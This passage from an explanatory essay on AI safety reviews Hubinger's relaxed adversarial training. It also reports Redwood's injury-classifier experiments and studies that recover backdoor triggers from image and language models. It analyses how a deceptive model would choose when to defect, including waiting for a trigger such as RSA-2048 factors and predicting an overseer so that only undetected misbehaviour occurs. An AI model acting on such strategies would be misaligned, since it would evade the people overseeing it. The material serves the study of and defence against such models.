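$$\int_0^1 p^m\,(n+1)\,p^n\,dp = \frac{n+1}{m+n+1},$$

and the probability of at least one failure is

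$$1-\frac{n+1}{m+n+1} = \frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

After 10 million training steps without a failure, the risk of failure is about 1% over 100,000 steps in use and about 99% over a billion.

A less pessimistic starting assumption would lower these figures. If the developers have other reasons to trust the model, as strong as the evidence from $k$ additional clean steps, the risk falls to $m/(m+n+k+1)$. For the risk to be 1% over a billion steps in use, $n+k$ would have to be about 99 billion. Nobody is going to test a model for that many steps, so evidence this strong would have to come from understanding the model.

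Continuing to train the model while people use it does not solve this problem, because the important difference between $n$ and $m$ is whether people can recover from a failure. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger describes each new input as a small deployment, since the model acts on it before anyone can correct the model.

### A deceptive model that fails at random

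The second case is a deceptive model that can't tell training from use and therefore misbehaves at random. Hubinger gives such a model a payoff of 1 for misbehaving at least once in use and 0 otherwise. If one misbehaviour in training is enough to get the model corrected, its chance of success is

$$U(p) = p^n\,(1-p^m),$$

where $p$ is now the probability with which the model chooses to behave well on each step. To find the best choice, set the derivative to zero:

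$$n\,p^{n-1} - (m+n)\,p^{m+n-1} = 0, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p^m = \frac{n}{m+n}.$$

The probability that this model misbehaves at least once in use is therefore

$$1-p^m = \frac{m}{m+n}.$$

This is almost identical to the result for random failure, even though the deceptive model fails on purpose. With 10 million training steps and a billion steps in use, its best strategy is to misbehave about 4.6 times per billion steps. It then has a 95% chance of getting through training unnoticed and a 99% chance of misbehaving in use. With only 100,000 steps in use, its best strategy is to misbehave at a higher rate. Training then catches it about 63% of the time, and it gets through training and misbehaves in use only about 0.4% of the time.

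Hubinger describes $m/(m+n)$ as the result of a maximum likelihood estimate for random failure, but this is not the usual sense of the term. After a clean record, the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate is $p=1$, which implies no risk. The formula instead comes from choosing the $p$ that makes a clean training run followed by a failure in use most likely. This is a sensible worst case because a deceptive model would choose the same value.

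The model might also misbehave selectively. Suppose it misbehaves on one input in 10 million on average, but only on the 1% of inputs that give it control of something important. Its rate of misbehaviour on those inputs is then one in 100,000. Even if the average rate is no higher in use than in training, the harm can be much worse than that rate suggests.

### When one failure is survivable

The numbers improve if a disaster requires $d$ failures and not just one. Hubinger's post considers two versions. In one, the failures can happen at any time during use, and in the other they must happen one after another. He finds the answers by numerical search. If $\varepsilon$ is the risk when a single failure is enough, his rough rules are

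$$\varepsilon_{\text{any time}} \approx \varepsilon^d \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{in a row}} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^d}{m^{d-1}}.$$

We can check these by hand when there are far fewer steps in use than in training. Let $q=1-p$ be the failure rate. A clean training run has probability of about $e^{-nq}$, and $d$ failures at any time in use have probability of about $(mq)^d/d!$. The product is largest at $q=d/n$. At that rate, the probability of $d$ failures in use is

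$$\frac{d^d}{d!}\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^d.$$

A run of $d$ failures in a row could begin at about $m$ places, with probability $q^d$ at each, so it has probability of about $mq^d$. The worst rate is again $q=d/n$, and the result is

$$d^d\,\frac{m}{n^d}.$$

When the period of use is short, $\varepsilon$ is close to $m/n$, so these agree with Hubinger's rules except for constant factors. For two failures, the constants are 2 and 4. A more precise formula in his footnotes also gives 4 for two failures in a row.

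With 10 million training steps and 100,000 steps in use, the risk of one failure is about 1%. The risk of two at any time is about 0.02%, and the risk of two in a row is about four in a billion. But the rule for failures in a row can greatly underestimate the risk for a popular product. With a billion steps in use, it gives about one in a billion for two in a row, because $\varepsilon$ can't rise above 1 however long people use the model. The direct calculation gives about 0.004%, some 40,000 times more. With that much use, two failures at any time are also nearly as likely as one.

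All of this assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. But a deceptive model that has started to act has no reason to stop after its first success. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger draws on Christiano to describe another way one failure can lead to others. If people have put many models in charge of different parts of society, one that goes wrong creates an unfamiliar situation for the rest. Some of those may then fail too, which makes the situation even more unfamiliar.

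### When training and use differ

The formulas above also assume that a model's inputs come from the same distribution in deployment as in training. Hubinger told the AXRP podcast that such assumptions "basically just don't hold" in practice, if only because "the date advances". Even a small difference may be enough for a deceptive model to tell that it is no longer in training.

He calls this conditional defection, and the model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 is an example. Its failure rate may be exactly zero in training and close to 1 once the condition holds, so developers learn nothing about the danger from any number of training steps without a failure.

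Hubinger built the penalty for this case, and in principle it works well here. Without having the factors, the overseer can use what it knows about mathematics and computing to estimate how likely somebody is to publish them, and it can read the model's internal rule to estimate what the model would do with them.

*Low Probability Estimation*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, shows how easily this advantage can disappear. It considers a similar loop, in which an attacker proposes a probability distribution over inputs and a mechanical estimator calculates how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe on inputs drawn from it. The attacker doesn't know the factors, so it must spread probability over an enormous number of candidates. If each factor has about 1,024 binary digits, a randomly chosen prime of that length has roughly a 1 in $10^{305}$ chance of being one of them. Even a perfect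 estimator would then report a negligible risk, and training on that estimate would not change the model's plan.

The objection applies to distributions that developers can construct in advance. Hubinger's overseer works from the description "contains the factors", which covers the right answer without anyone knowing what it is. But to use the description, the overseer has to reason about the model as a person would reason about a written rule, rather than simply feed candidate inputs through a calculation. The essay describes the RSA problem as unsolved for ARC's approach and reports that ARC acknowledges it. Hubinger's approach still has a milder form of the problem, because if the overseer considers a trigger extremely unlikely, the penalty is tiny and does little to train the behaviour away.

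Hubinger also asks whether developers could make the i.i.d. assumption true. If they could read the model's beliefs about its training inputs, they could use it only on inputs that it would have considered normal in training. Or they could train the model to hold the same beliefs about training and deployment, so that it "forgets" any difference it had learned. Either method would stop the model from waiting for a sign that it has been deployed, but it could still misbehave at random, so the risk would return to $m/(m+n)$, not zero.

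Another suggestion is to train several models and act only when all of them agree, so that one good model is enough to block a catastrophe. If each model has an independent 50% chance of being good, the chance that none of five is good is about 3%. But models that share training data and methods are likely to share faults, and if all five have the same fault, they provide no more protection than one model.

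### A model that learns for itself

A model may also do its own learning or searching while people use it, which Hubinger calls meta-learning. Suppose a company asks a model to design a trading system, and the model does this by training a second, smaller model. Even if the developers have good evidence that the first model isn't deceptive, that evidence doesn't automatically apply to the second, because a different training process produced it and could have gone wrong in its own ways. Hubinger uses the term "forwarding" for extending the safety guarantee from one process to the next.

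This can happen even if the first model intends no harm. A deceptive model could also misbehave through the search, by favouring designs that share its aims over designs that serve the company. Each step might look like ordinary engineering, and an overseer that judges only the model's immediate outputs would approve the finished trading system without detecting why the model chose it.

Hubinger thinks every proposal for inner alignment has this problem, and that it is especially serious for one proposal in his 2020 overview. In that proposal, developers confine a model to science and mathematics and use transparency tools to confirm that it never represents people internally. Such a model could still build another that does, so the overseer would also have to check what the second model might represent.

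### A model that has not yet turned deceptive

In the suboptimality alignment case, the model would become deceptive if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. Pseudo-inputs help with part of this because the adversary can propose "the model has a week to think about its own position" without finding the argument that would lead it to deceive. The overseer may consider that situation quite likely to occur in use.

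The hard part is estimating what the model would do next, because the overseer has to predict the outcome of reasoning that hasn't happened.

Other AI systems could make failure more likely by searching for situations that cause it. An overseer that estimated the probability of failure from how often those situations arise by chance would then greatly underestimate it. For example, a dangerous message being rare in ordinary conversation offers no protection if a rival system can produce it at any time.

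### A model that predicts the overseer

The last hard case is a model that has learned its own version of the checker and uses it to guide its behaviour. This could be harmless or even useful. A model that predicts whether the overseer would consider an action unacceptable, and stops if so, is doing what its developers want, provided its predictions match the overseer's judgments. The overseer has to look for cases where they differ. Hubinger thinks a record of how the model's version developed in training would help confirm that the model didn't build it in order to deceive.

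A deceptive model could use the same prediction to decide when it is safe to misbehave. Suppose the overseer recognises 99% of unacceptable actions. If a model misbehaves without regard to the overseer, each of its bad actions has a 1% chance of getting through. But a model that can predict the overseer perfectly can take only the bad actions that the overseer misses, so all of them get through. The overseer would still recognise 99% of a random sample of bad actions, but that figure would not measure how often it catches this model.

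## 2019 to 2022: What the overseer would have to see inside the model

Hubinger's penalty is only as good as the estimates of its overseer, $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, which relies on $M$, the model it is judging. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* divides this difficulty into two problems. The recursion problem is how to keep $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ from behaving unacceptably when $M$ does. The oversight problem is how $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, even if it were perfectly honest, would find the fault in $M$ and give training a way to remove it.

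### Judging a model with its own help

Hubinger needs the overseer to be trustworthy only for models that training could reach, not for every possible $M$. Training produces a sequence of models, and if the first is harmless and a bad one never arises, it doesn't matter how poorly an overseer would perform with a bad model's help. Hubinger also expects people to do part of the overseer's work, at least early on, so that $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ is more capable and better aligned than $M$ alone.

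In his concrete version, an older model helps judge newer ones. Suppose the developers trust $M_i$, and it would take at least $r$ more training steps to produce a model that could deceive $\mathrm{Amp}(M_i)$. They train for $r-1$ steps and save every version. If $\mathrm{Amp}(M_i)$ finds the latest version unacceptable, it inspects the version halfway back, then keeps halving the range until it finds a step where the fault appeared. With $r = 1{,}000$, this takes about ten inspections. The developers return to the version just before the fault and retrain from there in a way that avoids it.

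The model can become unacceptable long before step $r$, as long as the old overseer can still recognise the fault. But nobody knows $r$ in advance, and $r$ may shrink as models improve. A more perceptive overseer would make $r$ larger, so progress on oversight would also help with recursion.

An honest overseer may still have weaknesses that $M$ can exploit. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) expects "helper" systems, which train or check a main system, to be vulnerable. It subjectively rates the risk of exploitation as medium for amplification by imitation, where the main system has a high ability to exploit its helper but little incentive to, and as high for training on a learned reward, where the incentive is high too. By the same reasoning, adding Hubinger's penalty to imitation should increase the risk, because $M$ then gains something from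 a favourable verdict from the overseer.

### Four conditions for good oversight

Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability of unacceptable behaviour in use that the developers will tolerate. Setting recursion aside, Hubinger needs four things to be true:

1. If the overseer thinks a model's probability of unacceptable behaviour is below $\varepsilon$, it really is below $\varepsilon$.
2. If a model's probability is above $\varepsilon$, some pseudo-input exists that would convince the overseer of this.
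3. The adversary can find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
4. Training can find, without too much difficulty, a model that the overseer is confident is below $\varepsilon$.

To make accurate estimates, the overseer has to know which actions are unacceptable, which inputs are likely in deployment, and how $M$ would respond to them. Hubinger hopes the line between acceptable and unacceptable actions is clear enough for a model to learn. The overseer can be vague about how likely most situations are, as long as its uncertainty doesn't keep the penalty high no matter how $M$ is trained. However, if $M$ helps forecast its own deployment, it may have to learn how deployment differs from training, which a deceptive model needs to know.

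Nobody can sample the model's response to the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger argues that the overseer may still be able to predict it, because a condition that $M$ has no information about and can't test for shouldn't affect what $M$ does. The overseer therefore only has to consider conditions that could affect $M$'s behaviour, and it should know about those because it can consult $M$. This last step is optimistic, because a model might respond to a pattern it can't describe, just as people recognise faces without being able to explain how.

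Bad models are easier to reject if the overseer is suspicious by default. Suppose it gives any model it doesn't understand a 5% chance of catastrophe, and the developers will accept one in a million. A bad model can then pass only if the overseer lowers its estimate by a factor of 50,000, which it won't do for a model it doesn't understand. This suspicion also helps the adversary, which can point to a part of the network that nobody understands and propose a failure that nothing rules out. Christiano had considered building a good adversary the "most fundamental obstruction" to his version, and Hubinger's version shifts much of that work to the overseer.

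But the overseer will be just as suspicious of a good model. An overseer that rejected every model would satisfy the first three conditions, since it would never approve a dangerous model or need persuading to reject one, but it would be useless. Hubinger therefore considers the last condition the hardest and most critical. Training must be able to produce a model that is safe, competitive, and transparent enough for an overseer to become confident that it is safe. If the only models that pass are much weaker than the alternatives, developers will be tempted to skip the check. A good model should try to help the overseer understand it, but it may not know how its own weights produce its behaviour, so it may be unable to make them readable.

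### Proposing a bad case and recognising one

A commenter on *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* objected that the adversary has a much harder job than the model, $M$. The adversary must think of a bad situation in advance, while $M$ only has to recognise the situation when it arises, and may not have known beforehand that it would respond badly.

The commenter reports that Hubinger, in conversation, pointed to suboptimality alignment as an exception, the case of a model that would turn deceptive only after more thought or information. The commenter asked whether, in every other case, $M$ must already have considered the situation in some form, so that the adversary could read it from the model, much as Christiano had hoped. There seems to be at least one other exception. Suppose a model has simply learned to obey whoever holds an administrator's password, and has never considered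 what would happen if a criminal stole it. The model would do what the criminal asks without any further reasoning. An adversary could find the rule inside the model, but would have to come up with the theft on its own.

### Inspection, training and architecture

To specify how much the overseer must understand, Hubinger starts from Christiano's standard of ascription universality. Roughly, $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ meets it if we should trust its predictions over our own on every question, whatever we learn about what it or $M$ believes. Hubinger requires this only for questions that bear on oversight. But most of those questions are about the inside of $M$, so $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ would need more information about $M$ than $M$ itself has.

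He describes three ways to get there:

- **Inspection:** the overseer examines the trained model with transparency tools.
- **Training:** the developers reward the model for being easy to understand.
- **Architecture:** the developers design the network so that its structure is easier to understand in the first place.

Hubinger expected developers to need some combination of these, which would have to keep working as models grew. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* later divided transparency methods differently. His "open agency" means building a more transparent agent out of black-box components, for example by having one model write a plan in English for another to carry out. This resembles Hubinger's architectural route on a larger scale, and it doesn't require understanding the individual networks. Carlsmith uses "interpretability" to mean making the networks themselves less opaque.

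Hubinger also lists what he would like the tools to reveal. The overseer should see which facts about the world $M$ is using, including those it doesn't mention in its answers, and which factors most affect its decisions. If $M$ behaves well only while it believes someone is watching, the overseer should see that its output depends on that belief. The overseer should also be able to predict broadly what $M$ would do in situations that nobody can stage. If $M$ searches among possible plans, the overseer should know what $M$ is searching for.

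### Locating the objective, or doing without one

Hubinger sketches two schemes. The first assumes that the most competitive models will be coherent optimisers. Such a model would have a world model that predicts what will happen, a search procedure that considers possible actions, and an objective that ranks the results. Developers would design the network with a separate place for each, train it to keep them separate, and inspect it to confirm that none had spread into the others. The overseer could then check directly whether the objective was good.

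The overseer would need to check only that the world model and search procedure are value-neutral, which is a weaker requirement. A search procedure is not value-neutral if it is much better at finding ways to make money than ways to keep people safe, even when the objective weights both equally. Hubinger suggests testing for this with existing measures of an AI system's impact, which he interprets as measuring how far an action favours one set of values over others.

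In the comments, Shah guessed that many ways to achieve intelligent cognition don't separate easily into a world model, a search and an objective. He thought a system divided this way was worth studying for insight, but worried about proposing it as an actual plan. Hubinger replied that this was a fairly minor part of the post. Shah conceded the point and removed his opinion from the newsletter he was preparing, because he couldn't say clearly what bothered him. His doubt is still serious for this scheme, since checking the objective offers little protection if other parts of the network also steer the model's behaviour. Whether training produces an internal search at all remains a research question. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a "hidden optimiser" among the things that could make a model act unsafely after doing well in training.

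The second scheme avoids having to check an objective by training a model that has none. The model would only predict, and the overseer would inspect it to confirm that it hadn't learned to optimise. A human would use transparency tools to read what the model had learned about the world, and would make the decisions. Hubinger's 2020 overview calls a similar proposal "microscope AI". Its main weakness is competitiveness, because a human who has to study a model before each decision may be too slow for many jobs.

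Another commenter doubted that prediction and search can be separated. To predict Apple's share price on the day it reveals a new phone, a powerful model might have to work out whether Apple's engineers could solve some technical problem, and the best way to do that might be to search for a solution. Someone else suggested that a model that searched internally might still have a passive relationship to the world. Hubinger largely conceded the difficulty in his overview, where he thought it quite likely that any model able to answer "what is the best action for this agent?" is implicitly running an optimisation. Developers would have to exclude such questions, answer them without optimising, or find another way to make answering them safe, and an overseer could not simply reject every model that contained a search.

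### Why a finished model may be too late

Neither scheme specifies when the overseer should inspect the model. In an online exchange in November 2019, Hubinger argued that it must do so throughout training. He saw little hope of detecting and correcting a model once it was fully deceptive and working out how to fool the transparency tools. He wrote that "you've already lost" if someone can hand you an arbitrary model and ask whether it is deceptive.

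He later gave several reasons. A deceptive model will try to hide its deception. Even if the overseer catches clumsy early attempts, a more competent model may hide the next one. Finding that a model isn't deceptive now doesn't show that it won't become deceptive later. And training a deceptive model to look honest to the overseer may make it better at hiding.

He also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever behave deceptively. This reason is weaker than the others because the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. An overseer needs to judge only the models its developers train, and it can reject any it can't decide about.

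Hubinger was answering a researcher who thought his claim was probably false unless the model was much smarter than its overseer. The researcher expected an overseer with full access to the model to become very good at detecting deception if developers trained it end to end for that task. He thought monitoring all of training would give a stronger guarantee, but that detection could still work without it.

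To train such an overseer, developers need examples of deceptive models. In his 2020 overview, Hubinger noted a similar problem for debate, because teaching debaters to catch deception seems to require producing the models that everyone is trying to avoid. He later helped to produce some deliberately, and in episode 39 of the AXRP podcast (2024) he discusses "model organisms" of misalignment, which researchers build to study how misalignment arises and whether they can remove it. Researchers can test a detector on such models, but a detector that succeeds on them may still fail on others. Researchers who have not imagined a kind of deception are likely to have left it out of both their examples and their tools.

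### Checking for something that comes before deception

To get around this problem, Hubinger proposed that the overseer check for an acceptability predicate, a property that rules out deception or catastrophe in any model that has it, instead of checking for deception directly. If a model must lose this property before it can become deceptive, the overseer can look for the loss while the model still has no reason to hide it. This method, called precursor checking, also removes the need for pseudo-inputs, and a commenter on the 2019 post reported that Hubinger had come to prefer it for that reason.

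Hubinger had already begun looking for a suitable property in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), posted as evhub. He wanted whichever property was easiest to train and verify, as long as every model that had it and performed well was safe. He also wanted it to be mechanistic, meaning that it describes how a model works, because an overseer might confirm such a property by inspecting the model once. A behavioural property such as "never helps a thief" describes what the model does on every input, so confirming it by testing would mean trying every input.

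Corrigibility fits this badly, because a corrigible model might contain a pointer to what its user wants, and it wasn't clear how an overseer would recognise a correct pointer. A small error in the pointer could make the model serve something else. Hubinger hoped that a model would correct such errors if it trusted people's account of their short-term preferences more than its own. Another researcher, Wei Dai, asked what "short-term preferences" meant and how a model could separate them from long-term ones.

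Hubinger's leading candidate was myopia. A myopic model considers only how best to answer the current question and ignores later consequences. Deceiving the developers would benefit a model only later, so a myopic model has no motive to do it. Mechanistically, the model's search would stop at a boundary and never optimise anything beyond it. Hubinger thought such boundaries might be fairly common. For example, an agent with preferences about the world will update its beliefs to match the world but won't change the world to make its beliefs true.

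Myopia alone doesn't make a model safe, because a myopic model that is trying to give harmful answers will give them right away. Hubinger wanted to combine myopia with a task that is safe when done well, such as imitating a human who consults the model, and with ordinary adversarial training against other faults.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thought myopia had "the wrong shape". In his view, deception comes from a model's incentive to gain power, so the overseer should verify that the model penalises itself for becoming more able to achieve its objective. He expected this to reduce capability less than myopia would. Hubinger replied that myopia helps in amplification. A model trained to imitate a human who consults it might start giving blank answers if it cared about later questions, because blank answers would make the human easier to predict. A myopic model would only try to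 match the human on the current question. Hubinger added that without a way to verify myopia, developers might get a model that was only pretending to be myopic.

The researcher Abram Demski objected that even a short time horizon may be too long. A system that cares only about the next second might use up the world's resources in the first half of that second if doing so helped in the second half. Hubinger's 2020 overview avoids this example by defining myopia without a time horizon. A model is myopic if it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what a human would say, and non-myopic if it chooses by consequences. But the overseer then has to tell from a network's internals which way it is choosing.

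### Combining the method with amplification

Five of the eleven proposals in Hubinger's overview use relaxed adversarial training. The simplest adds the penalty to training by imitation. Hubinger compares this with intermittent oversight, in which the overseer inspects $M$ only when the developers update the version that $M$ is learning to imitate. Between inspections, $M$ could become deceptive and start to obscure its reasoning. A penalty applied throughout training could push $M$ away from deception before $M$ becomes deceptive, for instance by enforcing myopia. The penalty takes more of the overseer's time than intermittent inspection. It also makes $M$ more likely to pass, but possibly by teaching $M$ to satisfy the overseer without having the property the overseer is checking for.

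The other four proposals change what else $M$ learns, and so how hard it is to oversee:

- **Approval:** $M$ tries to win the overseer's approval instead of imitating it. This may make $M$ more helpful to the overseer, but it also rewards $M$ for fooling the human.
- **Recursive reward modelling:** $M$ learns from a model of what the human wants, which the human trains with $M$'s help. If the reward depends on a long series of actions, the overseer may be unable to insist that $M$ consider only the current step. It would have to check that $M$ ignores everything beyond the current task, which Hubinger thinks may be much harder.
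- **An added reward:** $M$ also learns to give answers that help the human succeed in some environment, such as a game. This might teach it to explain itself clearly, or to manipulate the human.
- **A separate agent:** a second model learns to act in the environment, while $M$ learns to help the human predict it. The developers then discard the second model and release only $M$.

The last arrangement partly avoids the recursion problem, because the overseer uses $M$ to judge a different model. But the overseer must still judge $M$, and a deceptive agent could interfere with $M$'s training or escape before the developers discard it. Hubinger's comparisons are arguments about incentives, and several could support either conclusion. Each proposal depends on whether the overseer can keep pushing training away from deception.

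### The path that training takes

Hubinger worked out what this would require in a research agenda that he drafted around 2020 and never finished. He published the central part in 2022. Let $S(M)$ mean that a model is non-catastrophic, $A(M)$ that it has the chosen property, and $O(M)$ that the overseer thinks it has the property. He asks for two basic conditions:

$$A(M)\Rightarrow S(M), \qquad\qquad S(M)\text{ and }O(M)\Rightarrow A(M).$$

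The first requires the property to rule out catastrophe. The second requires the overseer to be right whenever it passes a non-catastrophic model. Neither assumes anything about the overseer's verdict on a catastrophic model, which may be deceiving it. With myopia as the property, these conditions leave five possible kinds of model:

| Non-catastrophic? | Myopic? | Does the overseer pass it? | Where it lies |
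|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Usable models |
| Yes | Yes | No | Buffer zone (a false alarm) |
| Yes | No | No | Buffer zone (a real warning) |
| No | No | No | Danger zone, detectable |
| No | No | Yes | Danger zone, undetectable |

Training must start outside the danger zone and never enter it. To ensure this, Hubinger requires that no single training step can take a usable model across the buffer into the danger zone, and that every step inside the buffer moves the model away from danger. If the overseer can't inspect the model at every step, the buffer has to be several steps wide.

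He counts detectable deception as part of the danger zone because the penalty pushes a model towards whatever raises the overseer's opinion of it, and a clumsy deceiver may learn to deceive more skilfully. The developers would see the overseer raise an alarm and training apparently fix the problem. Early success could also mislead them, because there seems to be a safe margin around deception while models are bad at hiding it. That margin may vanish once models hide deception well, and a model could then go from harmless to undetectably deceptive almost at once.

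The hardest question for myopia as a precursor is also how quickly a competent model that begins to care about the future would work out that it should hide this. The overseer has time to react only if working that out takes many training steps. Hubinger's conditions describe what has to be true, but they don't establish that it is. He warns that large models may need few training steps to change, and that a small change in weights may produce a large change in how a model works.

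Developers also can't make the buffer as wide as they like, because it consists entirely of non-catastrophic models that they won't be able to use, and some of those may perform best. Hubinger therefore also requires that the best usable model be nearly as good as the best non-catastrophic one, and that checking the property not make training much harder. He thinks a randomly initialised network is probably safe to start from, because deception requires some understanding of training. He is less sure about the common practice of taking a language model that already knows a great deal and trying to make it safe afterwards.

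*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) orders the tools that developers might need into eight levels. In favourable cases, tools at the easiest level reveal some of what a trained model is doing. Tools at the hardest level would reveal the worst that a deceptive model might do, and would keep working even when developers trained the model against them.

The tree has no separate level for finding the worst behaviour of a finished deceptive model by inspection alone. Hubinger suspects that this would be as hard as understanding how training produced the model, and that it may only be possible by studying the training. An overseer that could follow training closely enough would see the model planning to evade inspection before the plan was complete. A commenter replied that this explains why watching training might be enough, but not why it would be the only way. Researchers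 who audit finished models for hidden aims are relying on there being another way.

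## From 2022: Using a model's internals to find real inputs on which it fails

Hubinger's penalty depended on an overseer that nobody yet knew how to build. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, started with the unrelaxed problem, in which the adversary must produce an actual input that makes the model fail. Christiano proposed the project, and Ziegler and colleagues carried it out. They gave human attackers a limited view of the model's internals and measured how much this view helped them.

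### Redwood's injury classifier

The system read three sentences of a story, mostly from fan fiction, and had to add a fourth without injuring anyone. Any new physical injury to a character counted as a catastrophe. Ordinary people can recognise an injury in a story, but the researchers had no program that could do so reliably, and the same is likely true of real catastrophes.

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote the candidate sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters scored each one from 0 to 1 on whether it described an injury. The system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold and generated another until one passed. The researchers applied adversarial training only to the classifier, so a catastrophe meant a sentence describing an injury that the classifier let through.

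They set the threshold at about 0.002, the lowest value that didn't make the stories noticeably worse. At that threshold, the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences and more than half of everything the generator proposed, yet human judges liked the filtered sentences almost as much as the unfiltered ones. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so rejecting so many sentences reduced quality only slightly. In the AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that he would expect a larger loss of quality on tasks with fewer good answers.

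The researchers trained the baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets. Contractors then attacked it by writing passages that contained an injury but scored below 0.05. They could see the score as they wrote. The researchers used GPT-3 to paraphrase the successful attacks, had people label the results, and added them to the training data. For the last round, the researchers gave the contractors a tool.

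A contractor using the tool started from an existing injurious passage and tried to disguise the injury. The tool highlighted the words most likely to affect the score, which it found by computing the gradient of the score with respect to each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. A large gradient means a small change in those numbers would change the score a lot. When the contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, ordered by how much each would lower the score. The contractor chose one that kept the injury and repeated the process until the passage got through.

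The researchers needed a person for this because a replacement can also lower the score by removing the injury. Ziegler told Filan that if they had had a model that could reliably tell the difference, they should have used it as the classifier.

The contractors took the following average times to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
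|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Training roughly doubled the time attackers needed to break the classifier. But a contractor with the tool could still break the trained classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than a contractor without the tool had needed before training. All of these times are short for a system that is supposed never to fail. If each further round of training doubled the time again, ten more rounds would raise it to about 440 hours, and later doublings would probably be harder to get than the first.

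Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary story snippets. Each classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious snippets in a test set of about 100,000, too few to tell the classifiers apart. Ziegler loosely related results on the ordinary test set to a deceptive model that misbehaves rarely and at random, and the time needed to find a failure to one that waits for an unusual situation.

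The failures that contractors found after training were somewhat milder. In the worst sampled failure of the baseline classifier, one character tells another to look at his hand because "It's your only one!" In the trained classifier's worst, a woman who has just died sees her father in the afterlife, which only implies that he has died too. However, when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more direct injuries than the contractors had, so the trained classifier still had blatant failures that the contractors missed.

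Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". He thought the definition of injury had been too broad, which made many of the failures debatable. He would have preferred to define catastrophe narrowly and train the classifier to reject a wider range of behaviour, to leave a margin for error.

The Redwood researchers thought methods that require a concrete failing input would reduce the risk from powerful models, but they were unsure by how much. They suspected such methods might prevent deception only if developers were fairly lucky in how training turned out. They had higher hopes for relaxed adversarial training, which doesn't need a concrete input.

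Filan and Ziegler also discussed whether looking inside a model gives an attacker information that training doesn't already use. Filan suggested that an attacker might notice a dangerous pattern in one of the network's layers. Ziegler replied that ordinary training adjusts the same layers and might already have used that information. He thought an attacker could still gain an advantage by comparing the model's computation with a general understanding of the task, because training uses only one example at a time.

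### Building an input from gradients

An attacker can also use gradients to build an input from scratch. This is easiest with images, because an image is already a list of numbers. The attacker starts with a random patch and chooses an output, such as "bullfrog". The gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's score for "bullfrog". The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, then repeats this many times. If somebody has planted a backdoor that makes the network output "bullfrog" whenever an image contains a smiley face, the patch may start to look like a smiley face.

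Without further constraints, the result is often a pattern that affects the network but that people can't interpret. Some tools therefore penalise jagged patterns or require the patch to work at many positions and on many backgrounds. Others adjust the activations of an image generator instead of the pixels, so that the result looks more like an object. An attacker can also see what a neuron responds to by building an image that activates it as strongly as possible.

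Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether such images help people find backdoors. They planted 12 backdoors in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Four responded to a small patch, such as a smiley face or a green star. Four responded to the style of the whole image, such as a wood-grain texture, and four to an ordinary object, such as a fork. Nine tools then built images designed to produce each backdoor's output. The researchers showed these images to 1,000 people, who tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

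With any single tool, people chose correctly no more than half the time on average. The three best tools were SNAFUE, a new tool that searched for natural images with activations similar to those of a synthetic patch, and two that used an image generator. People did best when shown the images from all nine tools, but the margin was not statistically significant. None of the tools reliably revealed the style triggers, although these triggers caused the wrong answer 82% to 100% of the time.

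Images built from neurons inside the network were less useful than images built from its output. Casper and colleagues thought this was because networks usually recognise a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and many of the neurons they visualised had little to do with the trigger. They also tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an existing image that most affect the network's output. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating a patch, even when the patch was in the image.

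The conditions were favourable because the tools were given the backdoor's output as a target, and the people chose from options that included the right answer. Planted backdoors also tend to link a trigger to an output unusually strongly, so an accidental fault may be harder to find.

### Recovering triggers from text

A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word can't become slightly different. *Patronus* (2025), a method for finding backdoors in language models, gets round this with an earlier technique, HotFlip, which uses the gradient to estimate the effect of swapping one word for another. If $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the embeddings of the two words, and $g$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss (a number that is low when the attack works) at the old word, the loss changes by approximately

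$$(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})\cdot g.$$

The attacker can calculate this estimate for every word in the vocabulary without running the model again, then test the most promising swaps. The estimate may be poor because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a word is a large change.

The number of possible phrases is also enormous. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, put it at about $30{,}000^k$ for a trigger of $k$ tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), or 27 trillion for three tokens. Instead of trying them all, they search greedily, starting with promising single tokens and extending them. A search that kept the best 100 sequences at each length and tried every token after each of them would need only about six million trials to reach three tokens. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a similar search, repeated for each output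 that an attacker might have chosen. A greedy search can fail if the parts of a trigger have no effect separately.

In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) developed a search method that uses full access to the model, and it recovered six backdoor triggers from a poisoned language model in under 1,000 steps. Their broader tests covered models with 33 million to 3 billion parameters. The method works backwards from partial knowledge of the model's output, so an overseer can't use it without some idea of what form the misbehaviour will take.

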